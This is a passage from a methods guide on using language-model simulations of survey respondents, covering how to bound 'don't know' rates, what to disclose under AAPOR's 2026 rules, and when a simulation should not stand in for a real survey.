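A researcher can get an interval for the share of people who answer "don't know" by running the method again with "don't know" coded as 1 and every other answer as 0. The calibration questions must come from surveys that offered "don't know" as an option. If the simulation never produces that answer, the interval has to run from zero to a value high enough to include the human rates on nearly all the calibration questions. That would at least show how little researchers can learn from the simulation about who has no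 opinion. The interval still covers only recorded "don't know" answers, because people who guess are counted as having an opinion.

### What to report, and when not to simulate

In 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its rules to cover simulated answers. AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and distinguishes AI-generated answers from theirs. AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires a description of how AI-generated answers were produced. According to AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026), researchers must also report how many human answers an estimate is based on and acknowledge any limitations that AI tools introduce. The March draft, AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026), said nobody should call AI-generated data a "poll" or a "survey".

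A report on a simulation should follow these rules and add what a reader needs to judge the missing opinions:

- the exact human question, its format and date, and the number of people who answered, said "don't know", refused or skipped it
- the model version, the full prompt with its answer options, the temperature, and how the researcher read the answers
- the first-attempt rates of don't-know answers in role, model refusals and unreadable outputs, each listed separately
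- the opinion-holding rate and the conditional split, next to the human figures and those of a random answerer
- how steady the simulated respondents are when asked again
- the results before and after each correction, and the number of human answers it used
- which missing answers the researcher filled in, and the result without them
- the interval, with a statement of whether it includes people who have no opinion

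For the same reasons, a simulation should not stand in for public opinion on a question unless real people have answered that question, or a very similar one, in a format that let them say "don't know". This is consistent with AAPOR's task force report, *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026). According to Ricottone's (2026) notes of the same title, replacing a survey with a silicon sample carries the greatest risk of the uses the report considers.

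Even with a pilot, some questions aren't worth simulating. If only 10 percent of 200 people in the pilot have an opinion, researchers can check the model's split of opinion against only 20 people's answers, which have a margin of error of about 21 points. The result to publish is the pilot's finding that 90 percent of people have no opinion, which has a margin of error of about 4 points.
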